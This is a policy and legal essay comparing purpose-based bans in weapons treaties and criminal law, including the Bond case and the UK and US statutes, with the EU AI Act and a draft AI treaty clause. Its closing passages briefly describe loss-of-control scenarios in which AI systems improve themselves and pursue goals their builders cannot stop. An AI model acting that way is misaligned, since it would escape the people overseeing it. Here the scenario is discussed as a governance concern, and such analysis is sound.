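Nuclear safeguards work because uranium can be weighed, its share of uranium-235 can be measured, and nobody can copy it. Uranium that enters a plant has to leave as product, waste or loss, so a gap in the accounts is a warning. A thief can copy an AI model and leave the original in place, so the developer's records show nothing missing. There is also no agreed amount of AI that is enough for a weapon, and no instrument that measures a model's danger as a percentage.

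The IAEA's authority is weakest over nuclear work that involves no nuclear material. Mohamed ElBaradei, then its director general, said in 2005 that it had no mandate to look for "every computer study on weaponization". The same limit would matter more for AI, because nearly all AI development is work on computers.

The closest equivalents to uranium would be the specialised chips used to train large models and the compute they provide. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that if states prepared first, they could make checking such chips no harder than the verification that nuclear arms control has managed. Baker also warns that early nuclear safeguards focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones.

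If states did declare their chips and data centres, an AI agreement could copy paragraph 19 and let a board act when a state stopped accounting for them. The rule would catch a government that hid a data centre or expelled inspectors, but not one that kept its chips where it had declared them and used them to train a model for attacks.

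## What happens when a purpose-based ban becomes criminal law?

Arms treaties bind governments, but individuals make and use weapons. The BWC and the CWC therefore require their members to control what people do on their territory, and Article VII of the CWC calls for criminal laws. When a country copies the treaty's definition into its criminal code, a rule that diplomats wrote mainly with armies in mind applies to private individuals.

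A very wide definition does little harm in a treaty between states, since no government would demand an inspection over a jar of weedkiller in another country. In criminal law, it lets prosecutors, who handle small cases every day, bring a serious charge over a minor act.

The United States copied the CWC's definition of a chemical weapon into its federal criminal code almost word for word in 1998. Section 229 makes it a crime to knowingly make, acquire, own, use or threaten to use one. The law keeps the treaty's exemption for permitted purposes and its types and quantities test, and it sets no minimum amount or minimum harm. The penalty is imprisonment for any term of years, or life imprisonment or death if a victim dies. The chapter containing section 229, *Chemical Weapons* (2011), also makes it a crime to assist or induce anyone "in any way" to do these things.

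### The case of Carol Anne Bond

In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant and that Bond's husband was the father. For revenge, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bond v. United States* (2014), she stole an arsenic compound, 10-chloro-10H-phenoxarsine, from the chemical manufacturer where she worked. She also bought a vial of potassium dichromate, which people use to print photographs and clean laboratory equipment, on Amazon. Either chemical can kill in a high enough dose, but nobody disputed that Bond only wanted to give Haynes a rash.

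Over about seven months, Bond went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on her car door, mailbox and door knob. The chemicals were easy to see, and Haynes avoided them every time but one, when she burned her thumb slightly and rinsed it with water. The local police took no action on her complaints, but postal inspectors set up cameras, which filmed Bond stealing an envelope from the mailbox and putting potassium dichromate in the muffler of Haynes's car.

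Federal prosecutors charged Bond with two counts of mail theft and two of possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal, and the trial court sentenced her to six years in prison, five years of supervised release, a $2,000 fine and almost $10,000 in restitution.

Bond argued that the US Constitution leaves local crime to the states. The Third Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, first held that she had no standing to raise that argument. The government then conceded that she did, and in 2011 the Supreme Court sent the case back. Bond now also argued that "peaceful" in the treaty meant "not warlike", so the ban did not cover private revenge. In its brief, the Department of Justice (2012) framed the issue as whether using a toxic chemical to harm another person could be a "peaceful purpose".

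The Third Circuit rejected both arguments in 2012. It admitted that the government's reading could turn every cleaning cabinet in America into a potential weapons cache, but thought nobody would ordinarily call an intention to hurt Haynes peaceful. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* quotes one of the judges, who agreed with the result but complained of the statute's "shockingly broad definitions" and asked the Supreme Court to reconsider the constitutional question.

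### Why the majority read the statute narrowly

In June 2014 all nine justices voted to overturn the decision, but for different reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, doubted that the CWC had anything to do with Bond's assault. He did not decide the point, because prosecutors had charged her under an American statute, not the treaty.

American states prosecute most ordinary crime, and federal courts do not read a federal law as taking over that work unless Congress clearly says so. Bradley (2014) points out in *Bond, Clear Statement Requirements, and Political Process* that courts developed this rule for purely domestic laws and that the Bond decision extended it to laws that carry out treaties.

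Roberts found section 229 ambiguous, though its text may seem clear, for three reasons: the definition was improbably broad for the term "chemical weapon", reading it so broadly had serious consequences, and the statute came from a treaty about warfare and terrorism. He therefore relied on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon", which he said depends on both the chemicals and the circumstances of their use. Bond's chemicals might be weapons if somebody put them in a city's water supply, but spreading them on a rival's door knob, which caused only a sore thumb, was not chemical warfare in any normal sense.

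Roberts also applied the government's reading to a parent who is tired of asking the children to clean the goldfish tank and considers killing the fish with a few drops of vinegar. Under that reading, the parent already possesses a chemical weapon. Roberts added that Pennsylvania's laws on assault, reckless endangerment and harassment could deal with Bond. State prosecutors had charged her only over harassing calls and letters, which was within their discretion.

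### The justices who thought the text was plain

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined on this point by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, reasoned that Bond's chemicals were chemical weapons because they could cause death or injury and she did not hold them for a peaceful purpose. He argued that when Congress defines a term, the term's ordinary meaning no longer matters.

Scalia also objected that the majority had made a broad statute unintelligible, since people would now have to guess which chemicals an ordinary person associates with warfare. The circumstances of use are no guide when somebody merely stores a chemical, and use is only one of eleven activities that the statute prohibits. He rejected Bond's reading of "peaceful" as "non-warlike" because Congress had written a separate exemption for pepper spray and other self-defence devices, which would have been unnecessary if every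 non-warlike purpose were exempt.

On this view the justices had to answer the constitutional question. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), a case about a migratory bird treaty, the Supreme Court had said that if a treaty is valid, so is a statute that carries it out. Scalia wanted to abandon that rule. He read the Constitution as giving Congress power to help the president make treaties, but not to implement them afterwards. Otherwise, he wrote, the federal government could sign a treaty with Latvia banning guns near schools and so gain a power the court had already denied it. Thomas would have limited treaties themselves to dealings between nations. Alito concluded that the CWC exceeded the treaty power insofar as it required the United States to punish acts like Bond's.

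Scalia had the better argument about the text. The definition covers Bond's chemicals regardless of how many people she might have hurt. Roberts also overstated his case when he wrote that the government's reading would "sweep in" the detergent under the kitchen sink. Detergent kept for washing dishes has a peaceful purpose. It becomes a weapon only when its owner plans to hurt someone with it, so the statute's real problem is that even the pettiest plan is enough. The goldfish example is fairer, because the definition covers harm to animals.

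Scalia's reading would have protected Bond, but without the 1920 rule, Congress could implement a treaty only where it had some other power over the subject, such as its power over interstate commerce. Rosenkranz (2014), a law professor who had urged the court to overrule *Holland*, called Scalia's opinion a masterpiece, while Meyer's *Trick or Treaty Power* criticised it. The critics have some historical support. Before the present Constitution, Congress could make treaties but could not force the states to respect them, and several states obstructed the 1783 peace treaty with Britain. One of the framers' aims was to prevent this from happening again.

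The majority avoided that problem by adding a sense of proportion that the definition lacks. The Salisbury poisonings four years later, when attackers also put a toxic chemical on the door of one person's home, help show the value of this approach. The treaty's definition covers both attacks without distinguishing them, but the majority's test separates them because a nerve agent is a recognised weapon of war and the Supreme Court counted assassination among the statute's core concerns. The distinction is sensible, but a defendant could not find it by reading section 229.

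### What the lower courts made of it

Lower courts have treated *Bond* as an exception for small cases. In *United States v. Fries* (2015), the Ninth Circuit upheld the section 229 conviction of a man whose chlorine bombs forced an entire neighbourhood to evacuate. The court reasoned that the bombs could have severely harmed many people.

Martin Kimber, a pharmacist in New York State, was a harder case. He thought a hospital in Albany had overcharged him for poor care, and he scattered liquid mercury there four times in 2011 and 2012. The first attack hit the emergency room, which had to close, and other parts of the hospital. In the last, he put mercury in a toaster, a salad bar and a container of warm chicken in the cafeteria. Nobody suffered mercury poisoning, but he received a fourteen-year sentence.

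Kimber argued that his crime, like Bond's, was local, had injured nobody seriously and involved a chemical that anyone could buy. In *United States v. Kimber* (2015), the Second Circuit rejected all three points. The hospital was the only trauma centre within 150 miles. Section 229 covers acts that could cause severe harm to many people, even if by luck they do not. Kimber also admitted that he had wanted to cause panic and drive patients away, which the judges called "quintessential terrorism".

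The resulting test is roughly whether the act could have seriously harmed many people. It also partly answers Scalia's objection about stored chemicals, because the amount a person stores gives some indication of the harm it could do. Roberts distinguished Bond's case from earlier prosecutions, one of which involved enough potassium cyanide to kill 450 people.

Factors other than the number of potential victims also matter. In *United States v. Le* (2018), the defendant had tried to buy ricin, a poison from castor beans, over the internet for the stated purpose of facilitating murder. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction under the biological weapons statute, partly because he had ordered online and used a false identity to have the Postal Service deliver the poison. That reason is weak by itself, because Bond bought one of her chemicals on Amazon. A stronger reason, given in JD Supra's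 summary of the ruling, *Circuit Affirms Conviction under Biological Weapons Act*, is that ricin is deadly in very small doses and has no antidote, while Bond's chemical was more likely to irritate than to kill.

Judges have been less willing to extend the exception to other fields. The Fifth Circuit (2023) declined to apply it to a federal law against child sex trafficking.

### Germs without a good reason

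The main American offence on biological weapons, in section 175 of the same code, covers anyone who develops or possesses a germ or toxin "for use as a weapon", and carries a maximum sentence of life. In October 2001, weeks after the 11 September attacks and during the anthrax letter attacks, Congress added a lesser offence. The United States Code (2022) makes it a crime to knowingly possess a germ or toxin of a type or in a quantity that research or another peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify in the circumstances. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the owner wanted a weapon, and the maximum sentence is ten years.

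The wording is close to the BWC's "no justification" standard, but doubt has different consequences. Under the BWC, states dispute who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive. In an American criminal trial, the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. The defendant may stay silent, and the jury must acquit if it cannot tell whether a culture had a peaceful purpose.

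Applying a purpose test to individuals also has an advantage, because criminal courts are better equipped than diplomats to find out what someone's purpose was. Police can search homes, read messages and question accomplices, and courts routinely infer intentions in burglary and drug-dealing cases. Le had stated his purpose, and Kimber set out his in a plea agreement.

The 2001 offence is still risky for people whose reasons are unusual. In May 2004 Steve Kurtz, an art professor at the University at Buffalo, woke to find that his wife had died of heart failure. Emergency workers noticed laboratory equipment and dishes of bacteria in the house. Kurtz was growing generally harmless species for Critical Art Ensemble, a group he belonged to that made exhibitions about biotechnology. FBI agents in protective suits searched the house and took his cultures, computers and manuscripts.

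Prosecutors put the case to a grand jury, a panel that decides whether to bring charges, and its subpoenas cited section 175. The jury indicted Kurtz for mail and wire fraud, but not for any weapons offence. It also indicted Robert Ferrell, a geneticist who had ordered about $250 worth of bacteria for him, for mail and wire fraud. Ferrell later pleaded guilty to a minor charge. In April 2008, nearly four years after the search, a judge dismissed the indictment against Kurtz.

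The Kurtz case shows that when holding germs without a good reason is a crime, investigators have grounds to demand the reason, and an innocent person faces a search and legal costs well before a jury considers any doubt. The case is often cited as proof that section 175 is too broad, but it doesn't prove that, because nobody established that art was an unjustified purpose and no court convicted Kurtz under the section.

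### The British version

The UK implemented the CWC through the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*. The treaty bars owners from holding too large a stock, even if they sincerely intend it for a purpose the treaty allows. Under the Act, the court instead considers the types and quantities of chemicals "in deciding whether permitted purposes are intended". An excessive stock is therefore evidence against the owner, who may still persuade a jury that it has an innocent explanation.

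The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* also gives people accused of using, possessing or transferring a chemical weapon two defences, which are "for the accused to prove". The first covers someone, such as a driver carrying a sealed drum with a false label, who did not know or suspect, and had no reason to suspect, that the object was a chemical weapon. The second covers someone who did know or suspect this and took all reasonable steps to tell the authorities as soon as practicable. Neither defence concerns the accused's purpose, so it seems that the prosecution must still prove that the purpose was not permitted.

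British courts have applied the statute to a man who denied planning to hurt anyone. In 2015 a jury convicted Mohammed Ali, a computer programmer from Liverpool, of trying to obtain ricin from a seller who turned out to be an FBI agent. Ali said he was only curious about what he could buy on the dark web. He received an eight-year prison sentence.

The *Biological Weapons Act 1974* sets a maximum sentence of life in prison. A clause added in 2001 makes it a crime to pass on germs or toxins that are likely to serve a non-peaceful purpose, if the person knows this or has "reason to believe" it.

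### A student with a hacking model

Suppose an AI treaty followed the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), and a country copied the treaty's definition into a statute. The statute would make it a crime to knowingly develop, possess or use an AI system that can damage computer systems, or help anyone do so. It would exempt systems intended for a peaceful purpose, as long as their type and scale fit that purpose.

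A student downloads a free language model with eight billion parameters. For her dissertation on software testing, she fine-tunes it on thousands of published exploits, which are short programs that take advantage of flaws in other software. The resulting model can damage computer systems, so the statute would cover it without the exemption. The exemption applies because research is a peaceful purpose and a collection of exploits suits her topic, and she is innocent as long as her purpose stays the same.

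Then she quarrels with her flatmate and uses the model to break into his laptop and delete his music. Her purpose is no longer peaceful, so the text covers her just as section 229 covered Bond. Drafters could exclude such cases with a threshold of harm, a requirement of knowledge or a threshold of scale. The table applies each separately to the copied statute.

| What the student does | Copied statute | With a harm threshold | With knowledge of the prohibited purpose | With a compute threshold |
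|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests her own computers | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Breaks into the flatmate's laptop | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Publishes the model, and a stranger attacks a hospital with it | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered, unless she knew of the plan | Not covered |
| Builds the model for a gang that attacks hospitals | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

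The harm threshold is the most useful of the three. It could limit the offence to people who intend to cause death, serious injury or the failure of an essential service. Drafters would need to base it on the intended harm, because a threshold based on what a system could do would cover almost any model that is good at programming. Ordinary law can deal with the flatmate's laptop. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 already makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to adapt a program intending that someone will use it to break into a computer. If the legislature wrote the threshold, judges would not have to invent one as they did for Bond.

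The student's knowledge matters most when she publishes her model. The word "knowingly" might mean only that she knew she had a model, which would protect nobody. If it means that she must know about the prohibited purpose, she is safe when a stranger misuses her work. The British formula is stricter because she would have to prove that she had no reason to suspect misuse. Anyone who publishes a hacking model has some reason to suspect it. Legislators might want that strictness for the most dangerous models, but it would also discourage students from sharing ordinary research.

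The compute threshold is the easiest to apply and the least suitable. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. If the student's exploits come to 50 million tokens, fine-tuning takes about 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, around four million times less than the 10^25 FLOP used to train the largest models. A threshold near 10^25 FLOP would exempt the student, but it would also exempt the gang's programmer, who needs no more compute than she does. Counting the original model's training compute would not help, since anyone who fine-tuned a large free model for an afternoon would then exceed the threshold.

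None of these clauses would prevent an investigation like the one Kurtz went through. The UK requires the Attorney General's consent before anyone in England and Wales can be prosecuted under section 2 of the *Chemical Weapons Act*, which contains these offences. An AI statute could include a similar check, but it would come after the search. The student would be better protected if her university had approved a description of the project before she started, because she could show it to the police on the first day. A hobbyist doing the same work at home would have no such record.

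## How does the EU AI Act use intended purpose?

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is the most developed AI law that depends on what a system is for. Under the Act, a company's own documents define the system's purpose, whereas the student's university-approved project description would only be evidence of hers. The Act governs systems that companies supply or use in the EU, so regulators can demand a company's files and test its products, which one treaty member can rarely do to another.

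### What counts as the intended purpose

EduVerse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the current wording of the Act's definitions. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends for it, in a particular setting and under particular conditions. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Under the definition, the purpose is found in the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and the technical documentation.

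Suppose a company sells software that reads facial expressions on video. Its technical documentation describes a tool for testing how audiences react to films, but its salespeople send employers a leaflet about spotting bored staff. The leaflet also counts as evidence of the intended purpose, so a regulator can establish that purpose from what the company wrote, without having to show what its managers privately wanted. But the company writes all of this evidence, so it can keep its real purpose out of the documents that determine the intended purpose.

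The Act partly makes up for this with the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means a use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. If a hospital tool helps nurses decide which patients to see first, receptionists may well use it when no nurse is free. The provider has to consider that risk even if its instructions limit the tool to nurses.

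The Act mainly uses a system's intended purpose to determine whether it is "high-risk". It lists uses such as hiring, marking exams and assessing creditworthiness, and requires providers of such systems to check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. The same text-ranking software can therefore be high-risk in a personnel office and almost unregulated in a music library.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, treats a part of a product as a "safety component" if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A part also counts if its failure would endanger people, whatever its provider intended.

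The same law postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, so nobody has yet had to defend a stated purpose under them. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published draft guidelines on the high-risk classification in May 2026.

### How Article 5 words its bans

Article 5 prohibits ten practices. Eight of the bans began to apply on 2 February 2025 and two on 2 December 2026. The academic paper *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) divides the original eight into absolute and relative bans. The table sorts all ten into finer categories, based on what an authority would have to show.

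| Banned practice | What an authority has to show | Accepted purposes or circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive techniques | An objective or effect of distorting behaviour, with actual or likely significant harm | None |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | The same | None |
| Social scoring | Bad treatment that is disproportionate, unjustified or unrelated to the original behaviour | None |
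| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Reliance solely on profiling or personality traits | Supporting a human assessment of verifiable facts |
| Building face recognition databases | Untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV | None |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | The inference and the setting | Medical or safety reasons |
| Inferring race, beliefs or sexual orientation from biometric data (measurements of the body) | The inference | Some sorting of biometric data, including by police |
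| Live biometric identification by police in public places | The use | Three listed purposes, normally with prior authorisation |
| Intimate images of a real person | Intended purpose, or a foreseeable result without adequate safeguards | The person's consent |
| Child sexual abuse material | The same | Lawful police work and safety testing |

The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people cover systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. Because the effect is enough, a regulator does not need to establish a motive. If a chatbot that poses as a friend leads lonely users to hand over their savings, the regulator can rely on what happened to them. *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, concludes that some bans can apply whatever the provider intended or knew, if the system has or may have the banned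 effect.

The test for manipulative AI is still demanding. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the Commission looks for a plausible causal link between the technique and the distorted behaviour. The law also requires actual or likely significant harm, so a company that plainly meant to manipulate its users would not break this ban if it neither caused such harm nor was likely to.

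The ban on building face databases through untargeted scraping works differently, because it applies whatever the database is for. The American company Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from the internet and sold its search service to police forces. Helping the police would be no defence under this ban. As with the nuclear test ban, the drafters gave up little by refusing exceptions, because few lawful activities need untargeted scraping.

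By contrast, the word "solely" weakens the ban on predicting crime. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, notes that police may still use prediction systems based on "objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to criminal activity. It adds that police may identify people from recorded footage on suspicion of any crime, because Article 5 restricts only live identification.

### Permitted purposes in the workplace

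The ban on emotion recognition comes closest to the CWC's design, since it prohibits an activity and then exempts certain purposes. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that the only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons. A call centre may not analyse its agents' voices to detect anger, but a hospital could use a similar system to help a patient who cannot speak, even if the patient also works there.

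"Safety" is the easier exception to stretch, because an employer could describe almost any monitoring as concern for its staff. The Commission interprets the exception narrowly in its guidance and does not accept general monitoring of stress at work. A regulator could also look at who receives the results. Safety is a believable reason if a lorry driver's anger sets off a warning in the cab, but much less believable if the readings go into the driver's yearly appraisal. Who receives the results is harder to fake than a stated purpose, though the company could still use the readings for both the warning and the appraisal.

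The text also bans putting such a system into service only when this is done "for this specific purpose". A company that supplies general voice-analysis software does not break the ban merely because a customer could use it on employees.

### Systems that can produce banned images

In 2026 legislators had to deal with a system that nobody had designed for the prohibited purpose. "Nudification" apps are marketed for turning ordinary photographs of people into realistic nudes. But Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Grok, a chatbot with many other uses, had contributed to millions of non-consensual sexual images. The Commission's November 2025 proposal banned neither, but the Council, which represents the member governments, and the European Parliament added a ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

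Under the final text, supplying a system that makes intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material, is illegal in two cases. One is that making such images is its intended purpose. The other has two conditions, and both must hold:

- The system's design, training or features make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification.
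- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that people have observed or reported.

An app called "Undress Anyone" would fall under the first case because of its name alone. An editor for holiday photographs would fall under the second if it undressed people whenever a user asked. A company would probably be within the law if it trained its editor to refuse such requests, filtered the results and closed off workarounds as it learned of them, even if a skilled user retrained a copy to undress people. The word "reproducible" also protects a provider whose system produces a single such image by chance.

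In the second case, a regulator needs facts it can test rather than proof of purpose. It can enter a few hundred requests, count the banned images and compare the company's safeguards with those of its competitors. Under the recitals, which explain the law, safeguards are enough if they match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of such images. That standard will change as technology does, so safeguards that are adequate one year could be inadequate the next. The standard is also harder to apply to models that anyone can download, because the provider cannot watch how people use them or withdraw the copies.

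Purpose still matters for deployers, meaning those who use a system other than for personal, non-professional activity. They break the ban only if they use the system "for the purpose of" making such material. An advertising agency that retouches swimwear photographs using an editor with weak safeguards does not break the ban if the editor accidentally produces a nude.

### What the Act leaves out

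The Act does not apply to systems that people supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". An image-recognition system sold to both an army and farmers is still covered because of its civilian customers, but one built only for the army is not. The Act therefore offers no model for judging military purposes, which an arms agreement would have to do.

The Act has two exclusions for research. One covers systems and models that developers create and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions. A company may therefore build a model that can produce banned images and study it in its laboratory. The recitals to the European Union's 2026 law confirm that the ban should not stop providers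 from developing such capabilities.

The BWC and the CWC prohibit development itself, while the Act mostly begins to apply when a system reaches a customer or goes into use. By then, its instructions, contracts and advertisements make its purpose easier to prove, but the Act generally cannot stop a dangerous project earlier.

The Act also excludes people's private use. A teenager who uses AI at home to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph is not a deployer under the Act, so the case is left to criminal law.

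### When somebody changes the purpose

An employer might buy a general writing assistant and use it to rank job applicants. This changes the system's intended purpose and makes it high-risk, because hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 25 then makes the employer the provider, with all the provider's duties, and the original provider is no longer responsible for that system.

This rule is sensible because the person who chose the new purpose knows most about it. But the employer did not build the model and may know little about how it works. The 2026 law requires the original provider to share documentation, warn of known limitations and give access for testing, unless the provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Many providers will probably put such a clause in their terms, which would leave the employer to meet its duties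 without that information.

Article 25 is among the provisions postponed to December 2027 or later, so this remains a prediction.

### Models without a single purpose

The Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. The introductory note *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that legislators added them after generative AI spread rapidly. The draft had assumed that a provider could say what its system was for. But a chatbot's provider can truthfully list writing letters, explaining tax forms, checking software and anything else its customers think of as its purposes, which does little to place the product in any one risk category.

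The Act therefore gives these models a separate set of rules. Providers must keep technical documentation, with some exemptions for openly released models. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which chiefly means models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

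This is a rebuttable presumption, a rule that treats a fact as true until the other side disproves it. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risks, for example because the training went badly and the model performs poorly. Intending the model only for customer service would be a weak argument, since the presumption concerns what the model can do. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider has to test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

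The presumption spares the Commission the difficulty that accusers face under the BWC, because doubt counts against the company. Companies can accept this rule more easily than governments could accept it in an arms treaty, because a provider that fails to rebut the presumption must do more testing and paperwork, while a state that failed to justify its germs would be in breach of the treaty.

The EU's rules also rely partly on compute instead of purpose when someone modifies a general-purpose model. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggested that someone who fine-tunes such a model becomes the provider of a new one if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. The student's hacking model would fall far below that threshold. If the original eight-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, and a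 third of that is roughly 100,000 times what she used. The test therefore misses people who give a model a new purpose with little extra training.

### Enforcement so far

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 179* shows that legislators brought the bans forward because of the "unacceptable risk" of certain uses, although the bodies that would enforce them were not yet in place. The Commission approved its draft guidelines only on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply, in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the bans mean. The German regulator, in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, stresses that Article 5 requires a separate assessment of each case.

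The guidelines also say that providers of general-purpose systems should build in safeguards against foreseeable prohibited uses and forbid those uses in their terms. The 2026 law made part of this binding, but only for sexual images.

Breaking a ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover. No authority appears to have published a decision in which it tested a provider's stated purpose against other evidence. National governments were slow to set up their authorities, and Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) cites a warning that many of these authorities might lack the legal powers to enforce the new bans.

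When the new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, the Commission first acted under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services. This is a practical place to start because an app's store description is good evidence of its intended purpose. General image tools will be harder cases because an authority has to judge their safeguards. The Commission's draft guidelines on the new bans are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

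Semenzin, a researcher whom Attack of the Fanboy cites, wants anyone who makes or shares an image to have to prove consent, so that victims need not prove that they refused. The 2026 law partly addresses this. Under its recitals, systems intended for intimate images should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. A provider without such records would have little to show a regulator, but the recitals do not specify who loses if a record exists and the person in the picture says it is false.

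## Could an AI agreement ban work by its purpose?

A treaty clause modelled on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) would cover a state that builds an AI model for a weapons programme. It would do almost nothing about a company that builds something dangerous for ordinary commercial reasons. With AI in the place of germs, Article I of the BWC might read like this:

> Each member state undertakes never in any circumstances to develop, acquire or retain:
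>
> 1. AI models, whatever their origin, of types and with abilities that have no justification for protective, scientific, commercial or other peaceful purposes;
> 2. weapons or equipment designed to use such models for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

The word "quantities" is the hardest to carry over from the BWC. A laboratory with 500 litres of anthrax culture has more than a vaccine trial needs, but the number of copies of a model is weak evidence of its purpose, since a popular chatbot may need thousands of copies running to answer its users. A model's abilities are a better check on its owner's explanation, so the clause requires a justification for those instead. Like the BWC, the clause does not settle who must show that a justification exists.

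### Four systems under the clause

The first is a targeting model, which picks out things to attack in drone or satellite images. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset made for training a model to find radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. Such a model has no obvious civilian use, so the clause covers it if "peaceful" means civilian. But the clause would then also cover software that helps a country shoot down drones over its own cities. If "peaceful" means only "non-aggressive", almost every army will say that its targeting software is defensive.

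States had less to lose by giving up germ weapons than they would by giving up targeting software. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), points out that germ weapons are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. Armies have no similar reason to give up targeting software, so a ban they might accept would have to cover a narrower purpose, such as attacking people without a human decision.

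The specimen clause is more useful against a protein-design model, which proposes new molecules for medicine or industry. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), it would ban a weapons laboratory from having a model trained to design toxins, even before anyone made a toxin.

Abilities that come with legitimate work are harder to judge. Lewis reports that American researchers have used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria such as *E. coli*. A team with that aim has little reason to train its model on viruses that infect people, so an inspector who found such data could reasonably ask why the team needed it. A drug company could more easily justify a model that recognises toxicity, because the model needs that ability to avoid toxic compounds. But Gupta and Reddie cite research in which a drug-discovery system generated thousands of potentially lethal compounds. The clause would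 allow the company's model until somebody decided to use it for poisons.

A frontier general-purpose model, one of the most capable of its day, would almost always pass a test of purpose. Its owner can justify its knowledge of chemistry by pointing to students, and its skill with software by pointing to programmers. A water plant's operator could not explain a stock of a thousand tonnes of chlorine, but nobody can point to a part of a chatbot that exceeds its users' needs. Drafters could require a separate justification for each dangerous ability. Few developers could explain why the public needs help making nerve gas, but they could easily justify help with finding software flaws, because people have to find flaws before they can repair them.

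The last case is a system that automates AI research by proposing changes to AI models, running the experiments and keeping what works. Its owner wants better products or faster science. Both purposes are peaceful, so the clause clearly does not cover the system. Yet this is the system that most worries some of the people who want a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, fear a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems and far surpass human abilities within months or a few years. Their draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival.

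### Whose purpose counts, and when?

Suppose a university publishes a protein-design model, a company abroad builds a drug-discovery service on it, and the defence ministry of the company's country then uses a copy to look for toxins. All three hold the same model, so a clause about "types" and "abilities" might permit all three copies or none. The agreement would have to make clear that each holder needs its own peaceful justification.

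On that reading, the ministry's state is in breach and the university's is not. The developer's purpose would be the easiest to document, but it is a poor guide to what later users do. The deployer's purpose is more directly connected to any harm, but a rule that covered only deployers could not stop a project during development. A treaty between governments could cover both by making each state responsible for its own purposes and for those of people on its territory.

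Projects that cross borders remain a problem. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires an employee in a second, who operates chips in a third. The country with the chips could truthfully say that it didn't know the company's purpose. Their draft addresses this by listing acts that each state must stop. These are funding, hosting, teaching or publishing prohibited research, whichever part of the work happens on the state's territory.

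The specimen clause depends on a model's abilities, which nobody can confidently predict before training, so at that stage there are only plans to judge. After training, testers can compare the model's abilities with its declared purpose, but by then the model exists and somebody may have copied it. A workable clause would probably need both a declaration before training and tests after it.

The word "retain" makes the duty continuous, so a peaceful model becomes illegal when its holder adopts a hostile purpose. But the model could also become legal again too easily. A ministry could use a general-purpose model to plan a cyberattack on Monday and to translate letters on Tuesday, when its copy would again have a peaceful justification. An army that had filled shells with chlorine would have to destroy the shells, but the ministry would have nothing comparable to destroy. For general-purpose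 models, the clause would in effect ban only hostile use.

### Harm without a hostile purpose

The automated research system illustrates the most serious objection to a purpose test. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons concern people who want to hurt others. But many AI researchers worry about loss of control, in which people who may intend no harm build a system more capable than themselves, the system pursues goals they did not choose, and they cannot stop it.

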